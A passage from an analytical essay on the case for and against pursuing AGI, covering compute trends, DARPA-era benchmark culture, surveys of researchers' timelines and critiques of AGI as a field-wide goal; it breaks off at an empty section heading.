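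So a good deal of the progress that impressed Sutskever came from new ideas. This makes the argument less dependent on a spending trend that might stop, but it also makes forecasting harder, because researchers can't extrapolate ideas the way they can extrapolate compute.

### Brockman before Congress

In his testimony, Brockman described general intelligence as the eventual result of a trend already under way in the field. To solve harder problems, researchers had let machines learn more for themselves, and the learning methods had become more general as a result. He argued that two supposed bottlenecks, data and compute, were easing. One of OpenAI's recent language models had learned from about 7,000 unlabelled books, and programs such as OpenAI Five made their own data by playing games. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI chips, and Brockman expected compute to keep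 growing quickly for at least five years.

He illustrated the scale with a phone battery that lasts one day. If it improved as much as AI's compute had, it would last 800 years, and after five more years of the same growth it would last 100 million years. He did not know whether such growth, with some better algorithms, would be enough for AGI. "We can't confidently rule it out," he told the committee, and in writing he called it unwise to be too confident "in either direction". His main request was for governments to measure AI progress so that they could rely on forecasts instead of intuition.

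Almost everyone else at the hearing who gave a view on timing expected AGI to take longer. Barbara Comstock, the chair, said in her opening remarks that it was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, thought it unlikely "for decades if at all". When Congressman Daniel Lipinski asked why their views differed, Brockman replied that most opinions on AGI rested on emotion or intuition, whereas OpenAI had looked at data. Persons answered that imitating human intelligence is very hard when nobody has properly defined or understood it. He also said the experts his office had consulted expected AI to assist people more than replace them.

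Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose team had built ImageNet, gave no date for AGI. She described AI as a science only 60 years old, perhaps still in its "pre-Newtonian days", and wanted it to augment people's skills. She said an intensive-care nurse does hundreds of different tasks in a shift, and AI could take over some of them, such as typing up charts, without replacing the nurse. Li had as much reason as anyone to be impressed by the ImageNet results, so her caution shows that not every expert took them as a reason to pursue AGI. Brockman got some support from Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s. Foster found the algorithms of 2018 not so different, but the increase in computing power "breathtaking".

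### What fast progress supports

Put together, Sutskever's talk and Brockman's testimony give roughly this argument:

1. Since 2012, deep learning has quickly solved problems in vision, language and games that had resisted other methods.
2. A few general methods did this in every area, and they usually work better with more compute.
3. The compute in the largest experiments has grown about tenfold a year and may keep growing for several years.
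4. Nobody knows how much more compute, or how many new ideas, AGI needs.
5. So nobody can confidently rule out AGI in the near term.
6. AGI could change the world very fast, and it takes time to prepare for that.
7. So people should start preparing now.

The conclusion about timing is limited because Sutskever attached no date or probability to "near term". Soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, he said in *Episode 85* of the podcast Voices in AI that AGI might take something like tens of years, and that nobody knew.

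*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a sceptical essay from around the time of the talk, warns against giving AGI a probability of, say, 10% within ten years merely because we cannot rule it out. Doing the same for many other possibilities, such as nuclear catastrophe, financial collapse and advanced nanotechnology, would imply that something extraordinary was nearly certain to happen soon. With 20 independent possibilities at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 88%. The essay puts the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

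Even that low figure might justify preparing. Synced quotes the philosopher Vincent Müller, who thought a chance of about 3% would be enough to motivate research on the risks if the stakes were as high as people feared. The risks Sutskever and Brockman listed were systems with badly specified goals, malicious use, and economic growth that does not improve human lives. Some research on these would be a small effort compared with the possible harm. The gap between 2% and 20% matters much more to someone deciding whether to reorganise a whole field around AGI.

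Sutskever's evidence could be criticised as selective. He chose tasks on which deep learning had done well, and Amodei and Hernandez plotted "selected results" that were famous and used a lot of compute for their time. A fairer test would count how many of the problems that researchers thought insurmountable in 2012 had been solved by 2018. OpenAI did not offer such a count, though Sutskever's list of unsolved problems and OpenAI's list of important results that used little compute made the evidence somewhat more balanced.

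Earlier predictions of AGI, including Simon's and Minsky's, had been badly wrong. OpenAI's leaders blamed the limits of early computers. In *Greg Brockman*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in 2019, Brockman argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the early failures of neural networks. He said the basic idea was sound, but researchers in the 1980s could run networks of only about 20 neurons, which could learn very little. Sutskever made a similar point about the 1950s, when computers were too small for learning but could run impressive demonstrations of hand-written logic, which misled researchers about what would work. This is a reasonable explanation of why old forecasts failed, but it doesn't show that the computers of 2018, or of 2025, would be large enough.

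The compute trend was also becoming very expensive. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, roughly Amazon's or Google's yearly research budget, in about four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might stretch this timeline to ten years. Carey therefore called Brockman's forecast of five more years "bold".

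OpenAI's Amodei and Hernandez had already accepted that cost would eventually end the trend. But they noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and that the many chips companies bought to run finished models could also be used for training. They concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. That claim is more careful than Brockman's, and Carey's figures do not contradict it.

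Carey's calculation also partly supported OpenAI's argument. He estimated the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, reasoning that a learning program as efficient as the brain could use that much compute to learn what an 18-year-old has learned. The middle estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about three and a half years. But the estimates ranged from 200, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 70 trillion, which was out of reach. This range supports OpenAI's premise that nobody knew how much compute AGI needs, and gives little reason to expect AGI by any particular date.

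In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's evidence was a reason to expect slower progress. People already knew roughly how capable AI systems were. If researchers had used far more compute than anyone thought to reach that level, each unit of compute must have achieved less, and progress would slow when the money ran out. Garfinkel observed that people in drug research treat fast-rising spending with steady results as bad news.

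*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Someone who had assumed a 12-fold rise in compute, and then learned that it was 300,000-fold, would have to lower their estimate of algorithm quality by a factor of 25,000 to keep their estimate of capability unchanged. The reply accepts that this is probably the right default, but argues that AI may instead have been more capable than people thought, since nobody can measure capability precisely. Garfinkel's argument seems stronger. OpenAI's study made expensive systems look more likely to arrive soon, but by itself it gave no reason to think that they would be more capable than people already expected.

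The objection most relevant to AGI is that a system can score higher without becoming more general. A network that makes fewer mistakes on ImageNet is still an image recogniser. *Thoughts on short timelines* did not count ordinary machine-learning results as milestones towards AGI. It said a real milestone would be a program that trained on one game and then played many others well, and its writer had seen nothing comparable. The psychologist Gary Marcus likewise thought deep learning was one tool among many and unlikely to produce AGI on its own.

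Sutskever replied that the method was general. He said on Voices in AI that the same learning algorithm worked for vision, speech, games and language, which suggested "some very deep generality". Brockman also pointed to this generality, and added that deep learning beat decades of specialised research and improved with larger networks, more data and more compute. Both men said that important pieces were still missing, and Brockman named reasoning as one. This is a good argument for the generality of the method, but in 2018 each trained system still did one task or a few closely related ones, so it was uncertain whether a general method would lead to a general system. Language models would soon provide much better evidence on that question.

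### From preparing for AGI to building it

To conclude that it should build AGI, OpenAI needed to add two premises to the argument so far. The first is that someone will build AGI whatever OpenAI does, and the second is that a laboratory must be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out.

Sam Altman held the first of these before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman also proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. He wrote the email three years before the study of compute, so the case for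 building AGI predates the evidence that OpenAI later gave for its timing.

Brockman gave a more general reason for thinking AGI inevitable. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that two people invented the telephone on the same day, and that if Einstein had never lived, someone else would have discovered relativity, perhaps 20 years later. In his view, an inventor can change the timing a little, but someone else would eventually have invented the same thing. In Congress, he said he did not think "we have much ability to change the timeline".

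With the Einstein example, Brockman seems to have conceded more than he intended. Twenty years is a short time in the history of physics, but if AGI arrived 20 years later, researchers would have 20 more years to learn how to control it. OpenAI wanted enough time for safety, so it could not treat such a delay as unimportant. Sutskever agreed on Voices in AI that most laboratories were not aiming for AGI, although he thought their ordinary work on algorithms contributed to it indirectly. If so, the ingredients of AGI would probably have come anyway, but how soon anyone combined them depended partly on how many laboratories were trying to.

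Brockman supported the premise about influence with the example of the internet. Its creators valued openness and let anyone connect, and in his view those "initial conditions" shaped it for 40 years. He thought setting such conditions was the only real freedom a technology's inventors had. In a 2019 conference conversation published by the investment firm Greylock, he added that building systems early lets people see their effects "before they've actually hit the world" and choose how to use them.

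An early builder probably has some influence of this kind. But the internet is only one favourable example, and Brockman conceded that it might now be moving away from its founders' values. A new laboratory at the frontier also adds competition, which can leave everyone with less time for safety, a risk OpenAI had warned about in its Charter. The argument works only if the good OpenAI does with its influence outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.

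DeepMind's founders had argued for the same goal since 2010, with more emphasis on its uses in science. Demis Hassabis summed up the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. His co-founder Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, had for years given about even odds of human-level AI by 2028, partly because computing power was growing fast. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave Altman a good reason to think that someone would try to build AGI with or without him. Once OpenAI joined in, DeepMind could say the same about OpenAI. As more laboratories act on the premise that someone will build AGI anyway, it becomes more likely to be true, though an agreement to wait among the laboratories or their governments would make it less so.

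## How most machine-learning researchers work on separate tasks

In 2018 most machine-learning researchers were trying to beat the best existing score on a particular task, and reporting such a score was the usual way to get a paper published. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this way of working to the late 1980s, when the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began to run contests instead of trusting eminent researchers to spend its money well.

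Their history draws on archives, a count of publications, and 45 interviews, including with former DARPA managers who had set up the contests, students of AI's founders, and researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. For the early decades, they also used the Stanford archive of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of commercial AI. They then searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for five approaches to AI. The count shows when each approach rose or faded, but their explanations of why depend mostly on what people told them, sometimes decades after the events.

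### From trusted people to set tasks

J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's first computing programmes, had the philosophy "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, much of it for Marvin Minsky's work, and for the next three decades leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon could count on grants of that size with few conditions. The demand for military relevance in the 1970s affected them less than it seemed to. Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA's staff found the researchers' attempts to explain the military value of their work so silly that the staff wrote those passages themselves, and the researchers never saw them.

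This freedom made it hard to tell whose ideas were working. John McCarthy thought intelligence came from logical reasoning, and Minsky thought it came from many simple parts acting together. Both camps demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as a simulated robot stacking blocks, and success on these rarely carried over to larger problems. Many of DARPA's managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant-holders reacted.

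Funding ran out in the late 1980s after expert systems failed. These programs applied if-then rules collected from specialists, and companies had invested heavily in them for complex jobs such as medical diagnosis. But people had to write every rule by hand, and one medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule excluding this. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition at the time, told Koch and Peterson that "AI" became "a dirty word".

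Speech recognition had an even worse reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears wanted to fund it again with a small budget, so he proposed a contest that would immediately show what the agency was getting for its money. Each team would build a program to transcribe speech, run it on recordings it had not processed before, and be scored on the share of words it got right. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods.

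Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon's program used hand-written rules about language. The company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words most probably correspond to a given series of sounds. BBN's program won narrowly, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

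The result is still one of the best arguments for benchmarks. Two contests settled whether rules or statistics were better, which twenty years of debate had not done, and the answer surprised nearly everyone involved. The drawback was that DARPA now chose the problems. It wanted programs that transcribed speech, translated documents and found information, and it had no contest for general intelligence. Researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence was, only on how to count mistakes, and one of them complained that it felt "like being in first grade again".

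### How a benchmark works

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how the habit spread beyond DARPA. It credits David Aha, then a graduate student, with putting a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 1993, and conferences began to hold their own contests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: something to predict, a dataset split between training and testing, a score, and a public ranking.

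ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of OpenAI's case for rapid progress, had all four:

1. Fei-Fei Li's team collected photographs and paid online workers to label them. About 1.3 million labelled photographs were free for anyone to use in training.
2. The organisers of a yearly contest kept a further 100,000 photographs for testing and did not reveal their labels.
3. Each team ran its trained program on the test photographs and sent in its guesses. The organisers turned these into a single error rate and ranked the teams.
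4. The winners published a paper with a table of results, and rival teams used the winning method as their starting point for the next year.

In 2012 AlexNet's error rate was about ten percentage points lower than its nearest rival's. Koch and Peterson note that its design was close to that of LeNet, a 1989 network. AlexNet's makers had found out how to train it on graphics chips, which let them increase the number of parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. In Koch and Peterson's count of papers, work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed flat even though the field was growing fast.

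Most papers report much smaller gains in a similar form. Trosten, a machine-learning researcher in Norway, describes the standard deep-learning paper as a three-step story. Researchers present a new method for some problem, test it on a few well-known benchmarks, and show that it beats all earlier methods, which makes it worth publishing.

A small gain can easily be luck. Suppose a program recognises 95% of all photographs correctly. On a test set of 10,000, the random choice of photographs will typically shift its score by √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. If a researcher tries 20 equally good versions whose mistakes are unrelated and reports only the best score, that score will be about 0.4 points too high on average. Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

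For this reason statisticians recommend locking test data away and using it as little as possible. ImageNet's organisers hid their labels, but many others published everything. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked even though the rules of statistics implied they should not. The long-run results support this, since errors on ImageNet fell by more than 20 points in five years. Luck cannot explain a fall that large, though it might explain a 0.3-point improvement in one paper.

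The complaint about individual papers still applies. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine-learning research, says the field still often judges work by benchmark numbers. It cites evidence that the choice of test set can decide which method scores best, and that changing only the random numbers used to start training can shift a score by more than the reported gain.

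### Why small gains pay

A doctoral student in 2016 might take the best image recogniser available, change how it handles small objects, and cut its error rate by half a point within six months. Reviewers could check the claim by looking at a table. Another student who wanted to build a program that could learn any office job would have no dataset, no score to beat, and no agreed way to measure partial progress. An early version would probably lose every existing contest to programs built for those tasks. The first student would have a paper, and perhaps several, before the second had any results to show.

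Koch and Peterson argue that when a paper needs a high score to get into a prestigious venue, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method. This can keep researchers away from AGI even if nobody disapproves of it. The researchers who met in Knoxville in 2009 to plan a route to AGI could not agree on how to measure progress, so their work had no place in a system that rewarded measured improvements.

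The incentive also affected what researchers measured. In the 1990s, papers often included a learning curve, which plots a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. The curve shows whether a program can learn from few examples, as people can. Tables showing only accuracy largely replaced learning curves. In these tables, a program that needed millions of examples looked no worse for it, and neural networks gained the most from more examples.

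From about 2012, the easiest reliable way to raise a score was to use a larger network with more data. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that a breakthrough in ideas is unpredictable, but with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement. This suited large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent about $6 billion. As these companies came to provide more of the funding, they took over from DARPA in deciding which tasks mattered.

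So individual researchers' caution helped produce scaling, which led to general-purpose models. Koch and Peterson find this ironic, and suggest that a focus on commercial tasks brought the field closer to its founders' dream than free exploration had. They are probably right about the methods and the funding, but they give too little credit to the people who wanted general intelligence all along. OpenAI was one of the laboratories that pushed scaling hardest, with AGI as its stated aim.

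### The researchers' own reasons

People worked on benchmarks partly for their careers, but many also thought it was the more honest way to do science. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' answers to questions about the field, Max Welling calls solid benchmarks the key to "keeping us honest". Anyone can test the claim that a program transcribes 92% of words correctly, and disprove it if it is wrong. After the expert systems, the field was known for exaggeration, so researchers had good reason to want claims that could be tested.

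Andrew Gordon Wilson adds in the same collection that benchmarks can help unpopular ideas. There was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" before 2012, and Wilson thinks a striking result on ImageNet, a test that everybody understood, changed people's minds. Without ImageNet, in Wilson's view, the change might have come many years later or not at all. This qualifies Koch and Peterson's claim that benchmarks make a field conservative. Benchmarks discourage ideas that need years before they score well, but an unpopular idea is hard to ignore once it has a high score. Neural networks were at that disadvantage for most of two decades, until graphics chips and large datasets helped them score well.

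Benchmarks also made the field easier to join. In the 1970s, a newcomer had to get a place in one of a few laboratories and learn its founder's theories. By the 2000s, a student anywhere could download a dataset and compare results with those of the best groups. That became less true as the leading results began to require thousands of chips.

Work on separate tasks is also useful. People want speech recognition, translation and search, and a better score on one of these tasks usually means a better product. Elham Tabassi of NIST, the US standards agency, told Koch and Peterson that technology advances when there is a clear application with a clear market, and when everyone knows what needs to be done.

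Many researchers accepted that they would understand their programs less well in return. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, while accepting a prize for an older method, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, who designed LeNet, replied that rejecting a working method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. François Chollet, then at Google, told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

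For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and noted every value used to justify the work. Performance came up in 96% of the papers. Only 15% explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. Highly cited papers are not typical, and authors with only eight pages leave out much of what they care about. But researchers deciding what to write about would have learned from papers like these to focus on performance.

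### The embarrassment of talking about AGI

Researchers also had a social reason to avoid the subject. The *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence [AAAI], 2025) says that before the rise of deep learning, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress their statistical rigor. The field's collapses had taught them to be careful, and they left speculation about the future to others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The panel describes a "general aversion to futuristic speculation" among academics, and says this aversion divided people worried about present harms from those worried about future ones.

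The term "AGI" was even more embarrassing than "AI." Shane Legg, who had suggested it, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that people who talked about AGI in the early 2000s were considered part of the lunatic fringe, and that DeepMind's founders still got a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. Sam Altman described a similar reaction to OpenAI in 2015. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that people thought OpenAI was insane to say it would work on AGI, and that an eminent scientist at a large industrial lab had privately messaged reporters to call the idea ridiculous and the team not very good.

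These are recollections, and both men benefit from a story in which they were right and the experts laughed at them. Altman's account is also slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI's founding announcement did not mention AGI by name. But AAAI's panel of 24 experienced researchers, most of them academics who don't benefit from such a story, remembers the same mood.

It is less clear how much the mood harmed anyone. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 despite its aims, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the most admired young researchers in the field, left Google to join OpenAI. Mockery could do more damage to a student looking for a first job than to a famous scientist or a rich founder. Nobody can count the people who dropped the subject to avoid it, because they left no record.

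Most researchers were silent about AGI in 2018, partly because they thought it was far away and partly because the subject was embarrassing to discuss. Anonymous surveys are therefore a better guide to what they thought than their public silence.

### What researchers say in surveys

The first surveys had very few participants, mostly people who already cared about the subject. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, lists one with 21 respondents at a 2009 conference on AGI and another with 35 at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence.

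AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later surveyed people who had published at the field's main conferences, and 2,778 answered in 2023. The group asked when, if science continued without major disruption, there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median respondent in 2022 gave a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, the date was 2047.

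A 13-year shift in one year, on the same question, is hard to dismiss, but the dates are much less reliable. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the median for doing every task better than people, which is nearly the same thing. Most respondents had probably never worked out a forecast and gave a number based on how the question was worded.

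*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that respondents to the same survey gave, on average, a 14.4% chance that within 100 years AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The median was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.

AAAI asked about goals as well as dates. It surveyed its community for the report it published in March 2025, and 475 people responded. About two thirds of them worked at universities, 19% in companies, and a fifth were students. More than half were in North America. Three of the results bear directly on OpenAI's mission:

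- 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly, as van der Weij, an AI safety researcher, reports.
- 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*.
- 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, although 82% wanted AGI under public control if private companies built it.

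Gizmodo takes the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong, because AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety match whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about a third of the respondents answered that part. If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would have a margin of error of about seven points even in a random sample, and people who choose their own topic are not a random sample. The majorities are large enough to remain majorities despite these problems, but the exact figures mean little.

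The wording of the questions matters more. For the question behind the 77%, respondents had to choose between an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and the direct pursuit of AGI. Altman could have chosen the first without giving up the second, since OpenAI's mission is to build AGI that benefits everyone. The answer shows that most respondents did not regard AGI as the field's main purpose, not that they wanted nobody to build it. The 76% likewise expressed a view about one method, so a researcher who expects AGI in 15 years, after two more major ideas, would be part of that majority.

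Together, the three answers suggest that respondents wanted research to continue, doubted OpenAI's way of reaching AGI, and did not think the field should organise itself around that goal. Another survey of AI researchers from around that time gives a similar impression. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, though the question gave no date. Four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should.

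It is hard to say whether opinion has moved since then. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AGI forecasts, gives the panel's median date as 2050. That is three years later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though the panel's definition requires less of the system. The institute asked different people a different question, so the later date does not mean that researchers have become more sceptical. But the panel's forecast does not support the idea that experts in general now expect AGI within a few years.

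Researchers' views on the pace of development show more signs of change. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not necessarily reverse AAAI's result, in which 70% opposed a pause, because some researchers could oppose a pause and still want development to slow.

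Staff at the leading companies have also become less embarrassed to talk about AGI. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research, but it does not ask for a slowdown. The signatories selected themselves, so their views may not be representative of staff at these companies. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds even the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence". By Altman's account, senior scientists would have written to reporters about a remark like that ten years earlier.

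Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it even more. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Someone who is wrong about such a short period can still be right about 2050. But both groups on the institute's panel have recently underestimated progress, so its median of 2050 may well be too late.

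## The case for specific goals instead of general intelligence

A good objection to making AGI a goal should not depend on AGI being decades away, because experts have lately underestimated AI's progress. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pursuit of AGI makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on. The paper, by sixteen researchers from universities, Google, the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere, appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It relies on examples and other people's studies, not new experiments. It describes six "traps" that also catch researchers with no interest in AGI, and claims that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

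### Six traps

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use one word for different goals and don't notice. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* reports that in January 2025, at the White House launch of a data-centre project, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told President Trump that AGI was "coming very, very soon". A listener could have taken this to mean a machine that equals an average person, one that outperforms people at most paid work, or something else. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it is healthy to argue openly about what a term like AGI means, as people also do with privacy and fairness.

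Vague goals lead to the trap of "supercharging bad science" because they make it hard to say what result would count as failure. In 2022, for example, researchers presented a model's ability to link particular objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, people who make such claims borrow an everyday word without asking whether it fits the human ability. Vague goals also make it easier to present an interesting chance result as confirmation of a hypothesis.

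"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a decision about what matters as if it were purely technical. An example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores systems by how well they achieve goals across all environments that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. A simple guessing game therefore counts for more than nursing. This weighting is a choice about which abilities are worth having, though it may be a reasonable one for a mathematician.

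In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide which goal wins, whatever its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example, because it measures success by economically valuable work. That definition counts writing advertisements but not looking after one's own sick parent. They apply the same criticism to the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which is how most of the field already works. High scores bring researchers money and reputation even when the scores are weak evidence of real-world usefulness.

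"Generality debt" builds up when developers call a system general and put off deciding what it has to do. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", and a system can fit one without fitting another. A system trained on a thousand tasks might be unable to learn a new one, while a system that starts with no skills might learn any of those tasks quickly. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant without asking which kind it is may not discover that the assistant can't learn new tasks until the staff switch to a new form.

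The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that a small group chooses goals that affect everyone. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's Charter contains no such definition, and the public, whom AGI is supposed to benefit, had no part in the decision. The cost of compute also excludes most universities. Another of the paper's examples is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. People identified the fault in 2015, and companies had still not properly fixed it more than eight years later.

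But that software was a specialised system, and nobody was trying to build AGI with it. The same is true of most of the bad habits the paper describes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show convincingly that the six problems exist, but their evidence that the goal of AGI makes them worse is much weaker. One test, which the paper doesn't include, would be to compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't and check whose results hold up when others repeat the work.

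### Many goals or one

They make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals specifically enough for other people to judge whether the goals are worthwhile and whether anyone has met them. A goal like "find strokes on brain scans faster without missing more of them" is specific enough, unlike "AGI for medicine." The field should pursue many goals by many methods, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and the people the results will affect.

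If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is even vaguer than AGI, and it is close to the stated purpose of OpenAI's mission. They defend it by arguing that people already have well-tested ways to check whether a technology meets its users' needs.

They also doubt that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps, because many people want AGI as a goal precisely to give the field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They think the words "intelligence" and "general" will feed hype however carefully anyone defines them. But they admit they cannot rule out a version of the goal that escapes these problems.

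A good reply is that vague goals have served other sciences well. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, or doctors on a definition of health. When the United States began its "war on cancer" in 1971, nobody could say exactly what winning would mean, and cancer turned out to be a large family of different diseases. The goal still attracted money and talented people, who worked out more specific goals as they went. McCarthy's complaint about programs that work only within preset limits is another reason to keep the larger goal in mind.

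The cancer example also supports the critics. Progress came one disease at a time, and doctors treated childhood leukaemia without waiting for a universal cure. Vague goals seem to work best when people turn them into specific ones that are worth reaching for their own sake. That gives some laboratories a good reason to aim at AGI, but it is only a weak reason for the whole field to do so.

None of the six traps depends on AGI being distant. If AGI is near, settling what the term means and who decides becomes more urgent. The advice to spread computing power evenly would be weaker, though, because one system that could do most intellectual work could also pursue most of the other goals.

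### Systems that assist and connect people

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2018 essay "Artificial Intelligence – The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" that imitating the human mind was a distraction from more urgent problems. His main example was a prenatal scan. A geneticist saw white spots around the heart of Jordan's unborn child and put the risk of Down's syndrome at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis would settle the matter, but it had a risk of about 1 in 300 of killing the foetus. Jordan found that the evidence came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. The spots on the newer machine were probably just noise. The parents refused the test and the child was healthy, but Jordan believed that other families were getting the same false warning every day and that some had lost babies because of it.

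The people in this story needed a medical system that kept track of how each measurement was made and whether it still applied, not a machine that thinks like a person. Jordan called this kind of work "intelligent infrastructure", meaning networks of data, computers and physical things that make life safer. He used "intelligence augmentation" for tools that extend what people can do, such as search engines. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), an American group that promotes computing research, highlighted Jordan's warning that the public debate was hiding both from view.

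But the scan can also support the case for general intelligence. The hospital's procedure failed, and a person with broad knowledge caught the error by asking a question that the procedure did not include. McCarthy's student with the barometer did much the same. A machine that could do this in every hospital would need a good deal of general intelligence. General-purpose models have also become some of the most widely used tools for augmentation, so the two aims overlap more than they seemed to in 2018.

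Jordan's priorities in that essay rested partly on the premise that human-like AI was still very far off. A later version of the argument does not need this premise. Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, objects that people who take the individual human mind as their standard forget how much of our intelligence is social and cultural, and treat the social effects of technology as an afterthought. A city gets its food every day through thousands of shops, farms and lorry drivers, none of whom understands the whole system. Even if an AGI replaced each of them, someone would still have to design the market. In the summary of a May 2026 podcast episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), Jordan still considers talk of AGI a harmful distraction for young researchers.

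### Testing a system that has no defined scope

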